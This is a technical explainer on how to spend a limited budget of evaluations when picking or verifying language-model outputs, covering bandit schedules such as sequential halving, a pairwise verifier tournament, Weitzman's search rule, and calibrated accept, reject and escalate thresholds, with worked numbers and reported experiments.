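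Suppose there are 16 candidates with scores between 0 and 1, and the best leads the runner-up by 0.1 and the other 14 by 0.5. H₁ is then 100 + 100 + 14 × 4, or 256. An even split must give every candidate as many evaluations as the closest pair needs, so its effort is proportional to 16 × 100, or 1,600, which is about six times H₁. If all 15 others trail the best by 0.1, H₁ is also 1,600, and a staged schedule has no such advantage. Audibert and colleagues note that an even split is optimal when there are only two candidates.

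### Sequential halving

No schedule knows the gaps in advance, so it has to discover which candidates are weak while it works. Sequential halving, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced, does this without any settings to tune:

1. Divide the budget equally among log₂ K rounds, where K is the number of candidates.
2. In each round, evaluate every remaining candidate equally often.
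3. Keep the half with the highest average scores and discard the rest.
4. Repeat until one candidate remains.

With 16 candidates and 64 evaluations, there are four rounds of 16 evaluations each.

| Round | Candidates | New evaluations per candidate | Total per candidate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 |

If the schedule keeps the scores from earlier rounds, each finalist ends with 15 evaluations, whereas an even split would give every candidate 4. Suppose the best candidate leads the runner-up by half the standard deviation of a single evaluation's error, and leads the other 14 by three standard deviations. The runner-up gets the higher average 24% of the time with 4 evaluations each, and 9% of the time with 15 each. The schedule eliminates the best candidate in an earlier round well under 1% of the time in this example,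 because the other 14 are so far behind.

Karnin and colleagues proved a limit on the error for scores between 0 and 1. With T evaluations, the chance of missing the best candidate is at most

3 log₂ K × exp(−T / (8 H₂ log₂ K)).

H₂, another measure of difficulty, is the largest value of i/Δᵢ², where i is a candidate's rank, counting the best as 1, and Δᵢ is its gap. H₂ is never larger than H₁. For the 16 candidates with gaps of 0.1 and 0.5, it is 2/0.01, or 200.

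The chance of error thus falls exponentially as the budget grows. In *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016), Carpentier and Locatelli proved that no method can achieve an exponent better than order T/(H log K) on every problem, where H is a measure of difficulty like these. *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) explains that this disproved a long-standing assumption that some algorithm could avoid the log K factor. Sequential halving is therefore close to optimal in how its error depends on the budget, the gaps and the number of candidates.

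The constants are much less precise. *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification* (2021) gives the lower bound with a constant of 400 in the exponent, thousands of times larger than the corresponding constant in the sequential halving bound. A team can use these formulas to see what makes a selection problem hard, but it should set its budget by testing a schedule on labelled cases.

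The first round also has to evaluate every candidate at least once. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) analyses how quickly sequential halving finds a nearly best candidate, and includes a variant for budgets too small to evaluate every candidate. Finding a nearly best candidate is often enough in practice, since a team rarely minds getting the second-best of 1,000 good answers.

### Successive rejects and optimal computing budget allocation

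Successive rejects, the earlier method of Audibert and colleagues, discards one candidate at a time. It has K − 1 phases, and by the end of phase k every remaining candidate has had

(T − K) / (L × (K + 1 − k))

evaluations, rounded up, where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. The candidate with the lowest average then drops out.

With 16 candidates and 64 evaluations, L is 2.88. The schedule scores every candidate twice and, because of rounding, discards 8 before scoring any again. It then scores the remaining 8 a third time and discards 3. Each finalist ends with 9 evaluations, and the schedule uses 58 of the 64. Compared with sequential halving, it bases the first cut on more information and the final choice on less.

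The chance that successive rejects misses the best candidate is at most

(K(K − 1)/2) × exp(−(T − K) / (L × H₂)).

In the example with H₂ = 200, this bound guarantees a 95% chance of success with about 4,500 evaluations. The bound for sequential halving requires about 35,000, and a similar calculation for an even split requires about 4,800. These figures reflect how loose each proof is and do not show which schedule works best. But the factor in front of the exponential favours sequential halving when there are many candidates. With 1,000 candidates, it is about 30, compared with about 500,000 for successive rejects. Karnin and colleagues report that their algorithm also outperformed existing methods in experiments, by a margin that grew with the size of the problem.

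*On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shahrampour, Noshad and Tarokh, 2016) treats halving the field and discarding one candidate at a time as cases of one general method. It proposes an alternative that divides the budget according to a nonlinear function of the number of candidates left.

Optimal computing budget allocation, which Chun-Hung Chen and colleagues developed for comparing simulated designs, does not eliminate candidates at all. It gives more evaluations to candidates that are close to the leader or have noisy scores. If candidate i trails the leader by Δᵢ and its scores have a standard deviation of σᵢ, the numbers of evaluations for two trailing candidates i and j should satisfy

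nᵢ / nⱼ = (σᵢ/Δᵢ)² / (σⱼ/Δⱼ)².

The leader, b, should get

n_b = σ_b × √(the sum of nᵢ²/σᵢ² over the other candidates).

For example, suppose three candidates trail the leader by 1, 2 and 3 points, and all four have equally noisy scores. Of 100 evaluations, the leader should get about 43, and the others 42, 10 and 5. A trailing candidate whose scores are twice as noisy as those of another with the same gap should get four times as many evaluations.

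The rule assumes that the gaps and the noise are known. In practice, a program scores each candidate a few times to estimate both, allocates a small part of the budget by the rule, and then updates the estimates. This method accounts for differences in noise that the basic versions of sequential halving and successive rejects ignore, but it makes the allocation depend on early estimates that may be wrong.

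### Early cuts and repeated mistakes

A good candidate with an unlucky first score can be eliminated before further scores correct it. Suppose the best of 16 candidates leads 15 equally good rivals by one standard deviation of the scoring error. Cutting half the field after one score each eliminates the best candidate 17% of the time. Waiting for two scores each reduces this to 9%, and waiting for four reduces it to 3%. When the first evaluator is very noisy, it is therefore worth using more of the budget in the first round than sequential halving does, even though this leaves less for the finalists.

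Schedules that never formally eliminate candidates carry a similar risk. Audibert and colleagues considered a method that estimates the difficulty of the problem as it goes and uses that estimate to allocate evaluations. If it overestimates the difficulty and the best candidate starts with very low scores, the method stops evaluating that candidate, so its average stays too low. The same could happen under optimal computing budget allocation, because it gives few further evaluations to candidates that appear far behind the leader. Giving every candidate a minimum number of scores reduces this risk.

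Except for Iyengar's measurements, all the calculations with repeated scores so far in this section assume independent errors. Suppose instead that half the error variance comes from errors that recur each time a candidate is evaluated, and that the total error variance equals the variance of the candidates' true values. The four allocations of 100 evaluations then have expected values of 1.77, 1.70, 1.54 and 1.24, so scoring 100 candidates once each is now the best of them, and repeated scoring is no longer worthwhile.

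Finalists in sequential halving also gain less from their extra scores when the evaluator repeats its errors. Going from 4 evaluations to 15 reduces the error variance of a candidate's average score by 73% when errors are independent, but by only 15% when half the variance comes from errors that recur in every evaluation of that candidate.

A schedule can still eliminate candidates in rounds under these conditions, but later rounds should use a different evaluator, such as one that runs tests or checks another aspect of the answer. If the new evaluator is much more accurate than the old one, its scores should have more weight in the average.

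### A tournament between language-model outputs

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, apply a staged schedule to long outputs, such as a full record of an agent's work on a programming task. A language model compares two outputs at a time and scores both. Comparing every pair among N outputs takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 190 for 20 outputs. Their pivot tournament uses fewer:

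1. It arranges the outputs in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours. Each output appears once in the first position and once in the second, which offsets any preference the model has for one position.
2. It chooses the k outputs with the best average results as pivots.
3. It compares every other output with each pivot, and the pivots with one another.
4. It selects the output with the best average result over all its comparisons.

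The tournament takes at most N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, or 74 with 20 outputs and 3 pivots. Like sequential halving, it uses a short first round to decide how to use the rest of the budget. But it doesn't eliminate any outputs, so one with poor results in the ring can still win.

Kwok and colleagues tested the tournament on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, with 20 outputs per task. They compared it with V1, an earlier pairwise selection method.

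| Method | Total comparisons | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One output, no selection | 0 | 52.6% |
| V1, smallest budget | 1,400 | 64.6% |
| V1, largest budget | 9,800 | 65.5% |
| Tournament, 1 pivot | 2,570 | 65.8% |
| Tournament, 3 pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
| Tournament, 9 pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 1,400 comparisons. The difference between using one pivot and comparing every pair is 1.6 percentage points, or fewer than two of the 89 tasks, so the evidence for a particular number of pivots is weak. There is stronger evidence that comparing every pair has little advantage over making far fewer comparisons.

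Kwok and colleagues also tried to make each comparison more accurate. A judge model usually gives a single whole-number score, so two outputs often tie. Their verifier instead averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. On pairs of outputs from Terminal-Bench, one of which was correct, the ordinary judge tied 26.7% of the time after one evaluation and 5.5% after sixteen. The verifier never tied, and one of its evaluations was about as accurate as the average of sixteen from the judge. The model has already computed these probabilities, so using them takes almost no extra computation, but the verifier needs access to them.

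Repeating the verifier's evaluation sixteen times raised its accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%. Kwok and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns to correlated biases on harder examples. In a separate test, they had the model judge whether each output met the specification, whether the final result had the right form, and whether the logs showed errors. Each judgment alone gave an accuracy of 75.2% to 76.4%, and averaging all three gave 78.3%. The two tests had different starting points, so the comparison is rough, but asking three different questions seems to have helped at least as much as asking one question sixteen times.

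In the main tests, the model evaluated each of three criteria eight times, for 24 evaluations per comparison. The method raised success on Terminal-Bench V2 from 83.1% to 86.5% by choosing among five GPT-5.5 outputs per task. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, so the method captured a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, it chose among three outputs per task, each from a different model, and solved 78.2%, compared with 76.8% for the best single model.

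### Checking claims that could change the choice

Some outputs are too complex to judge reliably as a whole but have parts that are easy to check. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) chooses among answers to questions about medical images by checking individual claims. Suppose nine candidate answers place an abnormality in the left lung and seven place it in the right. A single check of the side supports one group and counts against the other. If all sixteen answers say the image is an X-ray, even a perfectly accurate check of that claim cannot change the choice.

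Their method starts from the number of candidates that give each answer. At each step, it calculates how high the best candidate's score would be after each possible result of every available check. It then runs the check with the largest expected increase in that score per unit of budget and updates all the candidates the result affects. It stops when the budget runs out or no check seems worth the budget it would use.

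Checking individual claims can, in principle, take far fewer checks than testing whole candidates. If 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, six perfect claim checks identify the right candidate. Testing whole candidates one by one takes 60 checks to exceed a 95% chance of success. In practice, candidates rarely cover every combination, and checks are sometimes wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four sets of medical questions. One vision-language model generated 16 candidates per question, and a larger model from the same family checked them. Each question had a budget of 16 units. A simple structured check used 1 unit, a model's judgment of one claim used 4, and its judgment of a whole answer used 8. The method was between 0.26 and 0.58 percentage points more accurate than choosing the most common answer.

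It is unclear how much of this small gain came from choosing the checks well. The full method clearly beat checking claims at random on only one of the four sets, VQA-Med, where the difference was 1.11 points. On that set, random checking did worse than no checking, and it could not use the whole-answer judgments available to the full method. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the quality of each kind of check from the same data they used to test the method, which may make the results look better than they would on new questions.

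The claim checks were weak. On a scale where 0.5 means a check does not distinguish good candidates from bad ones, the larger model's claim judgments scored between 0.50 and 0.54, while its whole-answer judgments scored between 0.61 and 0.72. On VQA-Med, a whole-answer judgment therefore moved a candidate's score about six times as far as a claim judgment but used only twice as much of the budget. A claim judgment can affect many candidates at once, but this helps little when the judgment is close to chance.

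The available candidates also limited the results, as they did in Qu's tests. On MedXpertQA-MM, the most common answer was wrong for 1,333 of the 2,000 questions. For 706 of those questions, none of the 16 candidates was correct.

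## Set the thresholds for discarding, accepting and escalating

A schedule needs a threshold below which it discards candidates, and sometimes a second one above which it accepts them without a deep check. The right values depend on whether the team wants one good output or has to judge every output.

### When a candidate is worth checking

Suppose a team needs one good output. Let h be the chance that a candidate with a given score passes the deep check, and let J be the expected cost of finding a passing candidate from scratch. If the team discards the candidate, its expected cost is still J. If it checks the candidate at a cost of c, it has to start again with probability 1 − h, so its expected cost is c + (1 − h)J. Checking has the lower expected cost when h is greater than c/J.

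Dughmi and colleagues call this ratio the break-even threshold, t. They prove that it is the only solution of

(check cost) × E[max(h − t, 0)] = t × (draw cost),

where E is the average over newly drawn candidates. The lowest possible expected cost is the check cost divided by t.

For example, suppose that drawing and scoring a candidate takes 1 unit and checking it takes 10.

| Score | Share of draws | Chance of passing | Checking cost per expected pass |
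|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 0.6 | 16.7 |
| Middle | 30% | 0.2 | 50 |
| Low | 60% | 0.02 | 500 |

If only high scores exceed the threshold, the equation becomes 10 × 0.1 × (0.6 − t) = t, which gives t = 0.3. This is consistent with the assumption, because 0.3 lies between the chances of passing for middle and high scores. The expected cost is 10/0.3, or 33.3 units. Checking middle scores as well would raise it to 41.7, and checking everything would raise it to 83.3. A middle candidate is not worth checking because checking it costs 50 units per expected pass, while starting again costs 33.3.

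The threshold t depends on how much effort a check takes and how hard the task is. If a check took 1 unit instead of 10, t would fall to about 0.09 and middle scores would be worth checking. If the task were harder and every chance of passing were a tenth as large, t would fall to 0.03. A candidate with a 6% chance of passing would be worth checking on the harder task but not on the easier one. A team that used a cutoff of 0.3 for both tasks would check nothing on the harder one.

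Dughmi and colleagues also prove that storing weak candidates for later has no advantage. The cost of starting again stays the same however many draws have failed, so a candidate that is not worth checking now will not be worth checking later. This result holds only if the team knows the chances of passing and can draw as many candidates as it likes.

### Weitzman's rule for costly inspection

The break-even rule is closely related to an older result in economics. In Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), Pandora faces several closed boxes. Each contains an unknown reward with a known probability distribution, and opening a box has a cost. Pandora can keep only the best reward she finds.

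Weitzman gave each box a reservation price, z. Leaving out the delays and interest in his model, it is the solution of

cost of opening the box = E[max(reward − z, 0)].

A box's reservation price is the value z at which Pandora would be indifferent between taking z for certain and opening the box with z to fall back on. The best strategy is to open the boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once the best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

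This order can differ from the order of expected value. In Weitzman's example, a company is considering two research projects but will use the result of only one. Project alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Project omega costs 20 and saves 240 with a probability of 20% and nothing otherwise. Without delays or interest, alpha alone has an expected net value of 62.5 and omega alone has 28. Yet omega's reservation price is 140 and alpha's is 70, so the company should try omega first. It can then skip alpha if omega succeeds and still try alpha if omega fails. Starting with omega has an expected net value of 78, compared with 75 for starting with alpha.

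*Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019) shows a quick way to calculate the value of Weitzman's strategy by capping each reward at its box's reservation price, taking the highest capped reward, and averaging over the possible outcomes. Here the average is 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × (70 + 55)/2, which is also 78.

A box that contains a fixed reward R with probability h, and otherwise nothing, has a reservation price of R − c/h. If R is the same for every box, Pandora should open them in order of their chance of success per unit of cost, highest first. The break-even rule follows from adding the option of drawing a new candidate, which is worth R − J. Checking the current candidate is better when R − c/h > R − J, which simplifies to h > c/J. Weitzman noted that his model left out newly generated options, so Dughmi and colleagues needed a separate proof for that case.

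Weitzman's rule also requires Pandora to open a box before taking its contents. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) explains that simple rankings stop being optimal if she can take a box unopened. The best order for opening two boxes may then depend on what she finds in a third. She can still get at least half of the best possible value by either following Weitzman's rule or taking the box with the highest expected value without opening any, whichever is better. Accepting an output without a deep check is like taking a box unopened, and it makes it harder to choose what to check when outputs compete with one another.

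### Searching when the chances of passing are unknown

A team rarely knows how likely each score is to pass on a new task. ADAP, the algorithm that increases draws and checks in doubling steps, avoids this problem by using the scores only to rank candidates. Each of its stages works as follows:

1. Draw a new batch of candidates and add them to the unchecked ones from earlier stages.
2. Rank them all by score.
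3. Check them from the top until one passes or the stage's allowance of checks runs out.
4. If none passes, discard those that failed and begin a larger stage.

With a draw cost of 1 and a check cost of 10, the first stage has 8 draws and up to 6 checks, the second has 32 draws and up to 12 checks, and the third has 64 draws and up to 24 checks. Unlike the optimal rule, ADAP keeps unchecked candidates, because one that ranked too low to be checked in an early stage may be worth checking later. In the example with high, middle and low scores, ADAP would cost about 57 units on average, compared with 33.3 for the optimal rule and 83.3 for checking everything.

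Dughmi and colleagues prove that ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times the optimum, provided that candidates with higher scores are at least as likely to pass. The scores do not have to be accurate probabilities. But this bound is of little use for predicting performance at moderate cost ratios. Any method has to draw candidates until a good one appears, so checking every draw costs at most 1 + (check cost/draw cost) times the optimum. That is a factor of 11 when a check costs ten times as much as a draw. ADAP's guarantee is stronger only when a check costs more than 153 times as much as a draw.

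Some assumption about how scores relate to passing is necessary. Suppose a score has 1,000 possible values and all the good candidates share one of them. A team that knew which value it was would check only candidates with that value, but a team that didn't would need many checks to find it. Dughmi and colleagues prove that, if the relationship between scores and passing can take any form, every method will in some cases cost at least the optimum multiplied by a quarter of the cost ratio. When a check costs 1,000 times as much as a draw, that is 250 times the optimum.

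The tests of ADAP used problems from the HMMT mathematics contest and programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with a check costing ten times as much as a draw. Small language models generated 512 candidates per problem. A reward model scored them, and the deep check compared the answer with the published one or ran hidden tests. The table gives average costs. The "best fixed numbers" are the lowest-cost single choice of draws and checks that solved every problem in all ten random orderings of the candidates.

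| Method | Mathematics (27 problems) | Programming (83 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed numbers for all problems | 5,330 | 4,102 |
| ADAP | 1,819 | 748 |
| Best numbers for each attempt, in hindsight | 602 | 180 |

ADAP reduced the cost by a factor of 2.9 in mathematics and 5.5 in programming. Fixed numbers with the same average cost as ADAP succeeded in only 74% of attempts in mathematics and 88% in programming. When a check cost 30 times as much as a draw, the reduction grew to a factor of 7.2 in programming but stayed close to 3 in mathematics.

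Knowing the difficulty of each problem in advance would help even more. When Dughmi and colleagues sorted the problems into ten difficulty classes and chose the best numbers for each class in hindsight, the cost was 49% lower than ADAP's in mathematics and 37% lower in programming. A real system wouldn't have the correct answers needed to do this, but predicting difficulty well might achieve part of the saving.

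The assumption about scores held better in programming than in mathematics. The reward model ranked a correct program above an incorrect one 86.5% of the time, averaged over problems. In mathematics, the average was 59.7%, and on about 30% of the problems the ranking was no better than chance. ADAP still saved effort in mathematics, although it checked more than half of the candidates it drew.

These results cover only problems with at least one correct candidate, which excluded 33 of the 60 mathematics problems. On a problem that the generator cannot solve, ADAP would continue forever. A practical schedule therefore needs a limit on the total effort for each task, and its average effort should include the tasks that reach that limit.

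### When every output needs a decision

A team that has to judge every output can accept it, reject it or escalate it. The choice depends on how costly each mistake is compared with a deep check. Let a be the cost of a false accept and b the cost of a false reject, both measured in deep checks. If an output has a probability w of being good, and the deep evaluator is always right, the expected costs are:

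- accept: a(1 − w)
- reject: bw
- escalate: 1

Comparing these costs gives two thresholds. The team should reject the output if w is below 1/b, accept it if w is above 1 − 1/a, and escalate it in between. Kiyani and colleagues prove that if the score is calibrated, no other policy based on it does better.

Suppose a false accept is as bad as having to do 20 deep checks, and a false reject is as bad as having to do 5. The threshold for discarding is then a 0.2 probability that the candidate is good, and the threshold for accepting is 0.95. Candidates between the two are escalated to a deep check.

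| Chance that the output is good | Accept | Reject | Escalate | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18 | 0.5 | 1 | Reject |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.5 | 1 | Escalate |
| 0.90 | 2 | 4.5 | 1 | Escalate |
| 0.97 | 0.6 | 4.85 | 1 | Accept |

If the losses from mistakes are small enough relative to that of a deep check, the team should never escalate. With a = 2 and b = 1.5, for instance, rejecting has a lower expected loss than a deep check whenever w is below 0.67, and accepting does whenever w is above 0.5. These ranges cover every value of w, so the team should use a single threshold of a/(a + b), or 0.57, accepting candidates above it and rejecting those below.

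Kiyani and colleagues penalize error rates instead of individual mistakes, with a weight λ₁ on the false-accept rate. The penalty for one false accept is then a = λ₁ divided by the share of outputs that are bad. With λ₁ = 10, a is 20 when half the outputs are bad and 1,000 when 1% are, which moves the accept threshold from 0.95 to 0.999. If a team instead sets a penalty for each mistake, its thresholds do not depend on the share of bad outputs, although the calibrated score for a particular output usually does.

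### Calibration and sharpness

The two thresholds are correct only if the scores are calibrated. In the example, accepting an output with a score of 0.97 has an expected cost of 0.6. If only 85% of outputs with that score are good, the expected cost is 3, and escalating would have been better. A team with a labelled sample can calibrate the scores by replacing each one with the measured share of good outputs at that score.

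A calibrated score can still be useless. If half of all outputs are good, an evaluator that gives every output a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate them. Kiyani and colleagues call the missing property sharpness, which means that scores are often close to 0 or 1. They show that the average cost under the best policy is

E[min(1, a(1 − w), bw)].

The table applies this to three calibrated evaluators, using the same costs of 20 and 5. Each evaluator with two possible scores gives each score half the time.

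| Scores | What the team does | Average cost per output |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | Escalates everything | 1 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | Rejects half, escalates half | 0.75 |
| 0.02 or 0.98 | Rejects half, accepts half | 0.25 |

In the experiments on competition mathematics, the language model DeepSeek-Chat scored each solution from 0 to 1. On average, its scores were 0.467 away from the midpoint of 0.5 on easy problems and 0.358 away on hard ones, out of a possible 0.5. It also separated correct from incorrect solutions less well on hard problems, where correct solutions scored an average of 0.37 higher than incorrect ones, compared with 0.57 higher on easy problems.

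But confident scores can be poorly calibrated. On the easy problems, 92.2% of the solutions were correct, and the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) was 0.089. Giving every solution a score of 0.922 would have reduced this to 0.072. DeepSeek-Chat's scores were still useful for ranking, since it scored a correct solution above an incorrect one 88% of the time. But a team that treated the scores as probabilities would have set its thresholds in the wrong places.

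### Adjusting the thresholds during use

Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that needs neither calibrated scores nor a fixed mix of tasks. The team chooses a target false-accept rate α and a target false-reject rate β, and the algorithm adjusts the two thresholds as it runs:

1. If the score lies between the thresholds, escalate the output.
2. If it is above the accept threshold or below the reject threshold, usually accept or reject the output without a check. With a small probability q, escalate it anyway and follow the deep evaluator's verdict.
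3. If a check finds a bad output, raise the accept threshold if the score was above it, and otherwise lower it slightly.
4. If a check finds a good output, lower the reject threshold if the score was below it, and otherwise raise it slightly.

The random checks serve the same purpose as an audit of passed outputs, because without them the algorithm could not detect that its accept threshold was too low. The algorithm divides each adjustment by the probability of the check that led to it, as in an audit where outputs have unequal chances of selection.

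For example, suppose a team sets a target of accepting 5% of bad outputs, uses a step size of 0.01 and randomly checks 10% of the outputs outside the middle range. A bad output between the thresholds lowers the accept threshold by 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005. A bad output found above the accept threshold by a random check raises it by 0.01 × 0.95/0.1, or 0.095. A single check can move the threshold from 0.80 to almost 0.90, and rarer checks would cause larger jumps. The upward and downward moves balance when 5% of bad outputs score above the threshold, so the team should expect the share it accepts to be close to 5% rather than well below it.

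Kiyani and colleagues prove that the false-accept rate stays close to the target for any sequence of outputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, it exceeds α by no more than

(1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)) + ln(4/δ)/(3Nq),

where N is the number of bad outputs so far and η is the step size. The same formula applies to false rejects, with N as the number of good outputs.

This guarantee is weak until N is very large. With η = 0.05, q = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the false-accept rate could exceed the target by 35 percentage points after 1,000 bad outputs and by 3 points after 100,000. If 1% of outputs are bad, collecting 100,000 bad ones takes 10 million outputs. In the experiments, the error rates reached their targets much sooner. With targets of 5%, the final rates in mathematics were between 4.3% and 5.3%.

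The algorithm also did well on Sudoku with few deep checks. A language model filled in 4 × 4 puzzles one digit at a time, DeepSeek-Chat scored each move, and a program that had the solution acted as the deep evaluator.

| Target for both error rates | Puzzles solved | Deep checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| No deep checks | 33.6% | 0 |
| 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| 3% | 42.7% | 2.14 |
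| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Deep check of every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |

The first 2.14 checks per puzzle raised the share of solved puzzles by 9.1 percentage points, and the remaining 3.18 raised it by 1.5. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the scores were less sharp, the algorithm saved fewer checks. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 checks per problem, while checking everything took 2.8 checks per problem and reached 63.5%.

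The guarantee applies to the average over all outputs. If 10% of bad outputs belong to a difficult category, and the system accepts 41% of those and 1% of the rest, the overall false-accept rate is 5%. Kiyani and colleagues suggest context-dependent thresholds as future work. A team can already run the algorithm separately for each important category, although it then has fewer outputs to learn from in each one.

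### Choosing among several cheap evaluators

One cheap evaluator may suit easy outputs and another may suit hard ones. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, extended Selective Strong Verification to choose between them. Their algorithm, OMVV, keeps a separate pair of thresholds for each evaluator. For each output, it picks one evaluator at random, favouring those that have done well so far at a low cost. It measures this with a loss of

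λ(score − true label)² + (1 − λ)(evaluator's cost),

where λ sets the importance of accuracy relative to cost. OMVV can calculate the first part only for the evaluator it picked, and only when the deep evaluator supplies a label. It corrects for the missing labels by dividing by the probability of obtaining one, much as Selective Strong Verification does. Hajihashemi and Shen prove that the average loss approaches that of the best single evaluator, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T outputs.

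OMVV also adjusts each evaluator's raw scores, using past labels to fit a formula that combines the score with the share of the generator's other answers that agree with the current one. This adjustment may matter a lot, because on the MATH problems the cheap evaluators gave even incorrect answers an average score of about 0.83.

The tests used two small language models as cheap evaluators, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 compared with 1 for a deep check. Each of the four problem sets alternated between blocks of easy and hard problems. The target for both error rates was 20%. The table shows the results on 400 MATH problems.

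| Method | Problems solved | False accepts | False rejects | Average cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller evaluator only | 67.8% | 76.6% | 8.5% | 0.37 |
| Larger evaluator only | 69.8% | 58.5% | 8.1% | 0.34 |
| OMVV | 73.3% | 16.5% | 19.2% | 0.31 |

OMVV met both targets on all four sets, while the versions with a single evaluator missed the false-accept target on every set. These results may still be consistent with the guarantee by Kiyani and colleagues, because the MATH test had at most 2,000 answers, and with so few, the guarantee allows error rates far above the target. But they show that a team should not expect the algorithm to reach its target quickly when the screening scores are poor.

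The tests do not show how much of the improvement came from choosing between evaluators, because the single-evaluator versions did not use the adjusted scores. Hajihashemi and Shen attribute the gains to the combination. A fairer test would give a single evaluator the same adjustment. OMVV did shift towards the larger model on hard MATH problems, reducing its use of the smaller one from 55% to 19%. It solved 3.5 percentage points more problems than the larger evaluator, but with 400 problems that difference could be due to chance. The gap was wider on 200 logic puzzles, where OMVV solved 85.5% and the better single evaluator solved 75%.

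When a random check finds that an accepted answer is wrong, OMVV updates its thresholds but still accepts the answer. A safety team would want to reject the answer instead, as Selective Strong Verification does.

### When the deep evaluator also makes mistakes

The thresholds so far assume that the deep evaluator is always right. This was nearly true in the experiments by Kiyani and colleagues and by Dughmi and colleagues, because their deep evaluators had the reference answers or hidden tests. A deep evaluator without these makes more mistakes, which changes both kinds of threshold.

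#### Searching for one good output

The break-even rule minimises the cost of finding an output that passes, but that output may not be good. In the first example, suppose instead that 0.6, 0.2 and 0.02 are the chances that a candidate is good, and that the deep evaluator passes 95% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones. The chances of passing are then 0.59, 0.23 and 0.068. The rule still checks only candidates with high scores, and the expected cost rises slightly, from 33.3 to 33.9 units.

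If the team checks only high-scoring candidates, 97% of those that pass are good. If it checks every candidate, only 74% of those that pass are good, because most candidates are bad and 5% of the bad ones pass. A strict first screen therefore makes the final result more reliable and reduces the number of checks.

A team can include the cost of a wrong result in the rule. Let g be the chance that a candidate is good, f the deep evaluator's false-accept rate, and L the loss from ending the search with a bad output. If J now includes this loss, the team should check a candidate only when

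h > (c + (1 − g) × f × L)/J.

If a check takes 1 unit and a wrong result causes no loss, middle scores are worth checking. But if a wrong result causes a loss of as much as 500 units, the team should check only high scores. The team's expected total loss is then 36 units, compared with 66 if it checks middle scores too.

#### Judging every output

When every output needs a decision, escalating no longer has a fixed cost of 1. With a false-accept rate of f and a false-reject rate of m for the deep evaluator, the expected cost is

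1 + a(1 − w)f + bwm.

Comparing this with the costs of accepting and rejecting gives

reject if w < (1 + af) / (b(1 − m) + af)

accept if w > (a(1 − f) − 1) / (a(1 − f) + bm).

Doctors have long used the same thresholds to decide when to test a patient. Böttcher and Felder credit the thresholds to Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 work. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that a doctor should rule out the disease below the first threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the second. Treating a patient corresponds to accepting an output, and a positive test corresponds to a pass. When f and m are both 0, the formulas give the thresholds of Kiyani and colleagues.

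The table shows how the thresholds change when a = 20 and b = 5.

| Deep evaluator's error rate (both kinds) | Reject below | Accept above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 37.5% or more | 0.80 | 0.80 |

As the deep evaluator becomes less accurate, fewer outputs are worth escalating. The lower threshold moves more than the upper one because a false accept causes four times the loss of a false reject. Rejecting an output with a 30% chance of being good has an expected loss of 1.5. Escalating it has an expected loss of 1 if the deep evaluator is perfect. With error rates of 5%, that loss rises to 1.78, mainly because the deep evaluator might pass a bad output, so rejecting becomes the better choice. Once the error rates reach 37.5%, no output is worth escalating.

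A team with two deep evaluators may want to use both. Böttcher and Felder show how to find the probability at which one test becomes better than another. Suppose the evaluator with 5% error rates costs 1 and another with 1% error rates costs 1.4. With the same costs for mistakes, the more accurate evaluator is better for outputs with scores between 0.31 and 0.67, and the cheaper one is better for scores between 0.67 and 0.94. The extra accuracy is worth more at lower scores because a larger share of those outputs are bad, so a false accept is more likely.

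#### When the two evaluators share errors

These formulas assume that the deep evaluator's error rates are the same at every score. If it tends to make the same mistakes as the cheap evaluator, its false-accept rate will be higher among the bad outputs that received high scores. For an output with a score of 0.9, the expected cost is 2 if the team accepts it and 1.33 if the team escalates it to a deep evaluator with 5% error rates. But if the deep evaluator passes more than 39% of the bad outputs at that score, escalating costs more than accepting. The language models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* repeated nearly all of the cheaper model's most confident errors, so they would easily exceed that limit, and a team using them would need a different kind of deep check.

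The formulas should therefore use the error rates for the band that the output's screening score falls in. Estimating these rates requires a labelled sample with enough good and bad outputs in every band.

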